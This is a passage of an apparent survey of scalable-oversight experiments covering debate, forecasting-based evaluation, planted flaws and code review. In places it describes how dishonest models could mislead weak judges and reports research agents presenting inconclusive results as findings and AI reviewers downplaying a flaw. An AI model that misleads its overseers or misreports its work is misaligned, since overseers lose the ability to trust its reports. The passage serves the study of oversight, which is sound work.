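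The researchers think that for debate to help, the critic has to be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the other two. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in ordinary consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time. With a full debate, it did so 31% of the time and otherwise tended to summarise what the debaters had written. Because the conditions always held or failed together, these five pairings can't show whether both are necessary.

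The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge performed in consultancy. The original instructions for the programming task told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example. Qwen3.5-35B, the judge in the first pairing, sometimes responded by inventing faulty counterexamples. Removing these instructions raised its macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 with consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 with debate, so debate's lead fell to about 7 points.

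Replacing this judge with Qwen3.5-122B had a similar effect. Under the original instructions, consultancy rose to 0.81 and debate stayed at 0.84, leaving a lead of 3 points. In both cases, the lead shrank because the baseline improved while debate scored about the same as before. With only one prompt and one judge, the researchers would have reported a gain two to four times as large as they might have found with another reasonable choice.

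Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, which could explain some of its lead. To test this on the programming problems, the team had a second consultant independently solve the problem and defend its own answer. This made no significant difference when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.64, so extra arguments alone were not enough. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only that assessment gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, a single critique would give nearly the same results as a full debate with less computation per judgment.

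### Letting the models settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a collaborative alternative to debate. Two models that give different answers to a question read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the transcript and answers the question. In the debate condition, both models had to defend their original answers for all five turns.

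The questions came from GPQA, the larger SuperGPQA and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The team kept only the 620 questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma-3-4B served as judges. The table gives average accuracy across judges and question sets.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
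| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by almost 13 points on average, and in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. Debate scored well above the judge's unaided 19.6%, but no better than tossing a coin between the two models' answers, which would score 50% because exactly one model was right on each question. With 100% as the ceiling, debate recovered 37% of the gap from the unaided judge and −2% of the gap from the coin toss. Disagreement resolution recovered 53% and 24%.

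A stricter baseline ignores the judge and always takes the answer of the model that does better on such questions. It would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. An overseer wouldn't know for certain which model is better, but could make a good guess from general benchmark scores. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking were the only pair that did better together than the stronger model did alone.

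The judge's contribution is also unclear. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions in each set, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often the two models come to agree on the correct answer. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, so when it was paired with Claude, the outcome depended largely on Claude. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly and acknowledge that the models may still agree on a wrong answer. If the models are honest, the protocol could be a good way to get more accurate answers. But a judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer would offer almost no protection against a dishonest model that persuaded the other one.

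### Why the rankings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. When Khan and colleagues hid the story from model judges, accuracy was 76% with debate and 54% without it, according to Quanta Magazine. Kenton's team also found a clear benefit when the article was hidden, but little or none when the judge could see everything. Debaters can supply facts to a judge that hasn't seen the text, but if the judge already has all the information, they have to improve its reasoning, which is harder.

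The programming and grid puzzles show that debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge. In these puzzles, a judge can test an objection by working through an input or comparing a grid, but a judge can do little to check a claim that a reaction in organic chemistry yields a different product. The results for GPT-4o-mini, a judge in two of the studies, illustrate this contrast. Debate gave it the best results of any protocol on school mathematics, but on the graduate-level questions used by Jiang and colleagues, it averaged about 52% with debate, barely better than chance.

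Differences in baselines explain other conflicting results. Debate almost always beats assigned consultancy, but its results against open consultancy are mixed. Adding a second consultant didn't reliably help in the programming experiment, whereas two separate consultants beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations Jiang and colleagues tested. The consultants in Jiang's study were different models that always disagreed, so the second argument always gave the judge an alternative. In the programming experiment, both consultants were copies of one model and could easily have submitted the same wrong approach.

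Debate seems to help least when the judge is very weak or very strong. Gemma 7B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate when they could see the whole question, presumably because they couldn't follow or test the arguments. Among stronger judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone, and Qwen3.5-122B had much less need of a critic. These results would fit the idea that debate mainly helps judges that can confirm a mistake once it is pointed out but wouldn't have found it themselves. General ability doesn't identify those judges, however. Working alone, gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems, close to Qwen3.5-35B's 65%. Under the same instructions, Qwen3.5-35B gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B gained almost nothing, because its critic was no better than it was at spotting wrong solutions and it mostly stopped checking once the critic had spoken.

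## Forecasting questions whose answers arrive later

An answer key written by people is of little use once a model knows more than they do, but forecasting questions don't need one. When an overseer judges a model's forecast of next month's inflation, nobody knows the answer, so no expert can leak it and no model can have learned it in training. Researchers can later score the forecast against the official figure, even if the model forecasts better than every human. Unlike software tests and machine-checked proofs, forecasting questions can cover elections, epidemics and wars.

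### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is usually a probability, so researchers can't simply mark it right or wrong. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, uses the standard measure for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score:

(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

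Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will raise its interest rate by December, and an overseer lowers this to 60%. If the bank raises the rate, the model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the overseer 0.16. If it doesn't, the model scores 0.64 and the overseer 0.36. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 60% expects to score 0.24 by saying so and 0.28 by saying 80%, so the scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

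A single outcome is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance was 60%, the overseer was exactly right to lower the model's forecast from 80% to 60%, but the model will still get the better score six times out of ten. With corrections of this size on every question, the researchers would need about 190 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the overseer's advantage at the usual 5% significance level. If the model had forecast 70% instead of 80%, they would need about 750.

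Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Someone who always forecasts 5% for events that happen 5% of the time averages 0.0475 without any particular insight. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecast based only on how often such events happen, and compares two models only on questions both answered.

### An oversight experiment on open questions

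In an oversight experiment, researchers would choose several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months. The overseer first records a probability without help. The model then gives its own probability and argues for it, perhaps with a second model criticising the argument. The overseer accepts or changes the model's figure to make a final forecast. Once the questions resolve, the researchers score all three forecasts.

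An overseer who always accepts the model's forecast gets the model's score, so the overseer adds something only by beating that score. Lowering a forecast from 80% to 60% improves the score on average whenever the true chance is below 70%, the midpoint. The overseer therefore only needs to know which of the two figures is closer to the true probability. Researchers can't easily say what share of the possible improvement the overseer achieved, because nobody knows how well a perfect forecaster would have scored.

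Forecasting questions also make it harder to have the model mislead the overseer. In a debate about a story, the experimenter can assign one side a wrong answer, but nobody knows yet which answer to an open question is wrong. The experimenter could, for example, have the model argue for 80% when its own estimate is 50%, and measure how far the overseer's estimate moves toward 80%. Some of these misleading forecasts will score well by luck, which is another reason to use many questions.

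### People with a deliberately poor assistant

The closest study to this experiment is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial. They recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed the answers of 991. Each person forecast six quantities for the end of the year or the month of December, and could consult an AI assistant throughout.

One group used GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). Another group used the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group used an older, much weaker model that was told not to forecast.

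The answers were quantities instead of probabilities, so the researchers limited the effect of extreme answers and then measured how far each answer was from the truth, in units of the control group's standard deviation. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the noisy one (28% lower). The difference between the two GPT-4 groups wasn't significant.

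The table compares these errors with how far each assistant missed when the researchers asked it for a forecast directly.

| Quantity | Careful assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone | Control group's error | Error with careful assistant | Error with noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones transport index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
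| Bitcoin network hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question had a large effect on the comparison. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, with the price of a bitcoin, and the noisy group made this mistake less often. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but it shows that one question could change the ranking, so six questions can establish little even with 991 people.

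Participants can't have copied the faulty assistant's direct forecasts on every question, since the group whose assistant overestimated flights by 46% made the smallest errors on that question. But the researchers didn't compare participants with someone who simply accepted the assistant's answers, so they can't say how much people corrected them. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may have made people think harder, which would lower their errors even if they never noticed a flaw in its advice. Because each answer was a single number, the researchers also couldn't tell whether the assistant's overconfidence had spread to participants.

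Everyone in the study worked with a model, so the study also doesn't show whether either assistant was better than none. Its main lesson for oversight is that people's accuracy can improve with an assistant that gives bad advice, and that this improvement is poor evidence that they are supervising the assistant.

### Finding mistakes before the outcome

An overseer can sometimes prove that a forecast is wrong before the outcome is known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed asking a model several related questions whose answers must obey the rules of probability. If the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

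Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate a numerical violation with a hypothetical model that gives Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning an election and someone else a 70% chance. These should add up to 100%, not 120%. Lowering both by ten points would improve the combined Brier score whatever happened, from 0.74 to 0.72 if Trump won and from 0.34 to 0.32 if he lost. Someone who knows nothing about politics can therefore show that the two forecasts can't both be right, but not which one is wrong.

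The method also works on superhuman systems. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. In one position it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but once Black had played that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The move had given White a chance to checkmate. Contradictions this large were very rare, and giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of three to seven.

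Language models were much less consistent. In 11% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In the later study, more than half of the pairs from OpenAI's o1-mini were at least as inconsistent as a pair adding up to 110%. Both models are old now. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that current systems understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes misapply probability.

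A model can pass a consistency check and still forecast badly. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself about opposites. Paleka and colleagues found that some checks predicted accuracy far better than others. The best predictor was the rule that the chance of *A*, multiplied by the chance of *B* given *A*, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with Brier scores on two sets of questions. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the less consistent models tended to be slightly better forecasters.

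The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had used, but not reliably more accurate. The election example suggests why. The adjustment is certain to improve the pair of forecasts, but only slightly, and it makes the first forecast worse if Trump wins. Like the cross-examination in Bowman's experiment, these checks can't detect a model's errors if the errors are consistent with each other.

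### Testing on past events

Researchers who don't want to wait can ask a model about events that have already happened and try to keep the outcomes from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak in. Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and in 2025 a researcher gives a model that question as one that has already resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer.

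Search engines also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff is only a guideline, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after it, or using only events from after the model's release.

Restricting the documents a model can search doesn't remove what it learned in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) treats leakage through search and leakage through training as separate kinds, and warns that some risk remains even with strict date limits. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of models that read old statements by the US central bank. A model trained on commentary from 2022 can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring from a 2021 statement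 that it will. A single year contains too few varied outcomes to show whether the model is recalling or inferring.

Leakage would be especially damaging in an oversight experiment. A model whose training data included the outcome could present it as the result of careful reasoning, and an overseer who accepted the forecast would appear to have good judgment. Human overseers may also remember the event, so tests on past events are suitable only when the overseer is also a model, preferably one trained before the event.

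### Waiting, luck and the choice of questions

Live questions avoid most of this leakage but give slow feedback, as do long tasks judged by their outcomes. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved when the article appeared, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but any young benchmark of live questions will have this bias toward short horizons. An overseer who is good at judging forecasts for next month may not be good at judging them for the next decade.

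A forecaster can do well on many questions by luck if the same event affects them all. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who treats one result of that year's US presidential election as certain. If that guess is right, the forecaster does extremely well on dozens of questions about policy in 2025 and may outrank someone who allowed for both results. Researchers therefore need questions from several periods.

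Luck also matters when researchers test many forecasters and look at the best. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, so they can copy it. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post by Dominus (2026), examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. An oversight experiment needs the same comparison with deference, and it is hard to pass.

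Many forecasting questions also give an overseer little to assess. In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts, and many asked whether the number of incidents in a region would increase. The best way to answer these is usually to calculate from past figures, so an argument about causes won't help a judge much. Questions about one-off political or scientific events are more suitable, but they are scarcer and take more work to resolve.

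The Brier score also gives too little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues point out that when an event happens 5% of the time, going from always forecasting 5% to perfect foresight improves the average score by only 0.0475. Going from a score of 0.25 to 0.15 on questions close to a coin toss improves it by more than twice as much. A developer who most wants overseers to recognise signs of an unlikely disaster would have to score questions about such disasters separately.

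### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

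The evidence that AI has overtaken people is weaker. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering later questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that this baseline is old. In August, *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard. *Telling the Future* compares tournament wins to exhibition results because they aren't strict head-to-head tests.

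Even rough parity means that most people overseeing such a system would forecast less accurately than it does, and researchers can no longer find a group of experts who are clearly better. Outcomes are most useful as ground truth in this situation. But nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a weaker judge uses debate or critique to oversee forecasts on unresolved questions. Carro and colleagues note in their 2026 comparison of human and model judges that existing debate experiments rely mainly on questions with known answers. Some forecasting companies have several models debate a question before answering it, but they do this to improve the forecast, and no weaker judge has to decide which model to believe.

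Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already provides part of the material for such an experiment. It publishes forecasts and written reasoning by three AI companies' systems, alongside forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community, and tracks which questions have resolved. Researchers could show this kind of reasoning to overseers before the outcomes are known and record whether the overseers accept the forecast.

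Forecasts that bear directly on a decision are harder to test. A government might ask how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths, compared with leaving vaccination voluntary. Only one of the two policies will happen, so an overseer can check whether the model contradicts itself about the other, but can never compare that forecast with a real outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think they trail the top superforecasters.

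## Experiments on open-ended, long and agentic tasks

Much of the work that people now give to AI systems never gets an answer key, unlike exam questions, which have one from the start, and forecasting questions, which get one eventually. An agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own with tools such as a code editor or web browser, may produce a program, a research paper or a long record of actions. The overseer has no list of four options to choose from, and two good programs for the same job may look completely different.

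Reviewers can also miss errors because they are in parts that nobody reads. Suppose a program has three serious errors in different places, and a reviewer has time to read a random fifth of it. Even if the reviewer recognises every error they read, they have a 51% chance (0.8³) of finding none of them and less than a 1% chance of finding all three.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes why a stream of actions is even harder to oversee. Agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The overseer is often also the user, who wants to get something done and may not know exactly what the result should look like.

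Experts can read the whole output, but they are slow and they disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Experts may also lack the material they need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found public code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

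### Directing a model that writes software requirements

In the sandwiching study *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a model writes a requirements document for a non-expert who wants a website. The researchers scored the document instead of the finished software because reviewing a large program takes a lot of expertise, and coding mistakes would be hard to tell apart from misunderstood requirements.

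The researchers based the user's requirements on real websites. They collected each site's visible components and public descriptions, and had language models turn these into a detailed requirements document, which served as the hidden target. The conversation began with only a short request, such as to build a platform for sharing recipes.

In the protocol under test, the model first splits the request into a tree of smaller topics. For each topic, it asks the user to choose from or rank a few options, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. Once it has covered every topic, it writes the document. The score is the share of the target's requirements that the document satisfies.

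| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The study's headline 54% improvement is the relative gain over ordinary conversation with Gemini, which has the lowest score in the table. The relative gain over the coding tools was 19% for Gemini and about 4% for Claude.

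The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the document's five sections. With GPT-5, structured questions beat ordinary conversation by 16.7 points overall, but by no more than 12.8 points in any section. Giving the five sections equal weight reduces the relative gain from 33% to 18% for GPT-5 and from 54% to 31% for Gemini. Structured questions probably help, but it isn't clear how much.

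These results cover 37 test cases, with language models playing both human roles. DeepSeek-R1 acted as the non-expert and Qwen3-235B as the expert evaluator. The simulated user had the hidden target in its instructions, so it always had a complete and stable idea of what it wanted. Real users often lack one, and the method is meant to solve that problem. When human annotators answered 272 of the model's questions, they agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68% of the time.

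Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as this person answered more questions, so the answers were informative, but this doesn't show that structured questions work better than an ordinary conversation.

One conversation was about a tool for monitoring how quickly a website loads around the world. The model marked some options as recommended, and the person chose the recommended option for two of three questions. The resulting document left out the programming interface and command-line tool that the target called for. Accepting a recommendation is sensible for someone who doesn't know the subject, but it is also deference, because the model makes a decision that is then recorded as the user's choice.

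The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Rewarding it for getting fewer "don't care" answers from simulated users raised the score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding the evaluator's judgments to the reward raised it to 55.9%. A strict sandwiching experiment would allow only the users' reactions, which alone gave less than a third of the gain. The researchers describe the documents as expert-level, but the best set met about two-thirds of the requirements, and no experts supervised the model for comparison.

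### Flaws planted in research proposals

Researchers can also plant known errors in open-ended work, as *FindTheFlaws* did in worked solutions to problems. In the earlier *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to criticise code. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* counts this approach among the main forms of scalable oversight.

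*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in plans for machine-learning experiments. A Claude model extracted the facts of one important experiment from each of 981 prominent papers from three leading conferences, and rewrote them as a proposal of about 1,000 words. The model then planned a flaw that would undermine the experiment's conclusion and edited the proposal to include it. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Other model calls checked that the original proposal was faithful to the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that a reader could find the flaw without seeing the paper.

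The instructions for the study's human checkers give a simple example of a design that tunes a model's settings on the same test data later used to measure its performance, which inflates the result. The design also includes a claim to follow established best practices, which makes it sound more rigorous without changing the method.

The test consisted of 1,858 pairs, after the researchers removed pairs that were easy for some models. A model read both versions and chose the one it judged sounder, then did the same with the order reversed. It got credit only if it chose the original both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, although it was right 66% of the time when each order counted separately. When models were right in only one order, that order usually put the original first.

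The models often noticed the relevant detail but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They excused flaws as standard practice, repeated the flawed proposal's own justification, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. One model called a decision to exclude certain failures a red flag, but praised the same decision when it read the proposals in the opposite order. Another claimed to remember the original paper and misquoted it.

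On a harder subset of 896 pairs, models did better when the researchers told them that one proposal contained a flaw. They also improved without this hint if they received separate critical reviews of both proposals. The test with reviews is the part of the study closest to an oversight protocol, and it suggests that critics can help a judge even when the judge doesn't know that a proposal is flawed.

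In practice, an overseer has no clean copy to compare with the flawed one. When models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse this way than when it saw the proposals side by side.

Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, and from their verdicts estimate that 86% of the full set is valid, meaning that the planted flaw is a real one. When reviewers judged a pair invalid, it was mostly because they thought the edited version was a reasonable alternative. Opus 5 failed on 22.1% of the pairs, so it missed between about 9% of the real flaws, if its failures included every invalid pair, and about 26%, if they included none. Reviewers judged only 66% of the pairs that three of the strongest models had all failed to be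 valid, so invalid pairs are more common among the hardest pairs, as in other difficult question sets.

Before they learned which version was the original, the reviewers preferred it in 59% of cases, even though the page highlighted the differences. The sample was chosen to include many pairs that models had failed, so this figure isn't a fair measure of human skill. It still suggests that even trained people find such flaws hard to judge.

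### Experts who grade complete studies

Expert graders can catch errors that nobody planted. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own code to prepare and analyse the data. In another 100, fixed programs handled the data, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. A further 80 runs tested the fixed programs and the human checkpoints separately.

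Three economists or quantitative social scientists graded every run against fixed criteria, without being told which workflow had produced it. The majority decided each grade. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Agents alone | Checkpoints and fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
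| The causal method was credible | 31% | 65% |
| The text matched the results and sources | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

The second and last rows seem to contradict each other because Zhu and colleagues didn't count a run as a failure if the person refused to publish it. Of the 100 runs with checkpoints, 35 had no credible causal method but only 16 counted as failures, so people must have refused to publish at least 19 flawed runs. That leaves at most 81 runs that went forward, and at least about a fifth of those were faulty.

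Leaving out refused runs is reasonable, because a checkpoint is supposed to stop bad work. But someone who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, and the study doesn't report how much sound work the checkpoints stopped. The grading also can't have been completely blind, because a record that ends with a human refusal could only have come from the workflow with checkpoints.

One refused study examined how a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents affected inflammation. The agents planned to compare rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. This works only if the two groups had been changing in similar ways beforehand, and a fixed statistical test showed that they hadn't. The AI reviewers at first played down the problem and suggested that a smaller sample might fix it. After further rounds of review they treated it as serious, and the person refused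 to publish.

The 80 additional runs, 20 for each combination of safeguards, give some idea of which safeguard made the difference. There were 14 failures with neither safeguard, 9 with only the human checkpoints, 7 with only the fixed programs and 4 with both. The fixed programs cut failures from 23 in 40 runs to 11. The human checkpoints cut them from 21 to 13, a difference small enough to be chance. The evidence that human attention helps is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests, particularly as the scoring favours checkpoints by leaving out refused runs.

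Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents couldn't look up the papers' results because they weren't public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. These reviewers weren't blinded, but they knew the questions unusually well because they had spent months on them.

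The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as findings. Each agent spent less than half its model credit. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but think the papers were too poor for either bias to matter.

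The agents also had to submit their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers found many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction, so finding the flaws did little to improve the research. Testing whether the AI reviewers can also recognise good research would require giving them the original papers.

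### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Programmers oversee AI output every day when they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged (accepted into the main program) per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

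The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. Yet neither reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, nor later fixes became more common as a share of changes.

Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention, but we can't confirm this from these figures, because people revert a change only when somebody notices a problem. The invented figures below show how review could get much worse while the revert rate stays the same.

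| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| With a serious error | 40 | 80 |
| Errors caught in review | 30 | 40 |
| Errors noticed later and reverted | 5 | 10 |
| Reverts as a share of merged changes | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Errors nobody has noticed | 5 | 30 |

A steady revert rate is useful evidence that obvious breakage has not increased much, because developers would notice it quickly. It is much weaker evidence about subtle security holes or code that will be hard to change in two years.

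Merge rates are less informative because they record the reviewers' own decisions, so a reviewer who approves everything produces a merge rate of 100%. A quick merge does not necessarily mean a careless review, either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, but it suggests that developers may give some agents simpler tasks. Pull requests from four of the five agents also attracted more comments than people's did.

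Other measures of reviewers' effort conflict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular public projects. Someone may have read some of these without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower.

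*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in public AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

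### Realism, cost and certainty

The studies of planted flaws, graded research and code review have nearly opposite strengths.

| Design | Realism | Cost | Certainty of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Realistic text, but only one known flaw and often a clean copy for comparison | Low per item once the software works, plus human checks of a sample | High when experts confirm the flaw, but other flaws may go unrecorded |
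| Expert grading | Complete work with natural errors | High, mainly for the experts' time | Moderate, because experts disagree and may favour their own approach |
| Records of real work | Highest, with real deadlines and reviewers | Low if a company shares its data | Low, because unnoticed errors leave no trace |

The expense of expert grading comes mostly from the experts' time rather than from running the AI. In the social-science study, each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost at most $1.50 in model use, so all 280 runs cost no more than about $420. But three experts had to grade each run, for a total of 840 reviews. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days.

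The hidden target in the requirements study made scoring as easy as it is with planted flaws, but the correct answer is less certain, because a document can leave out something the real website had and still describe a website that the user would be happy with.

Planting flaws in real work would combine some of these strengths. A company could add a hundred changes with known errors to its normal code review and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as someone removes the rest before release. If reviewers caught 60, the company would know that they catch roughly 50% to 70% of errors of that kind. It couldn't learn this from merge and revert rates. Reviewers who knew about the test would probably read more carefully than usual, so their normal catch rate might be lower.

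## Overfitting oversight methods to the test setting

A protocol can do better in an experiment without making anyone better at overseeing a model. Its designers may have tried so many versions that one succeeded by luck. The protocol may depend on a convenient feature of the task, or the model may have learned to exploit one judge's mistakes. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that a method fits the details of the setting it was developed in and does worse elsewhere.

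### Trying until something works

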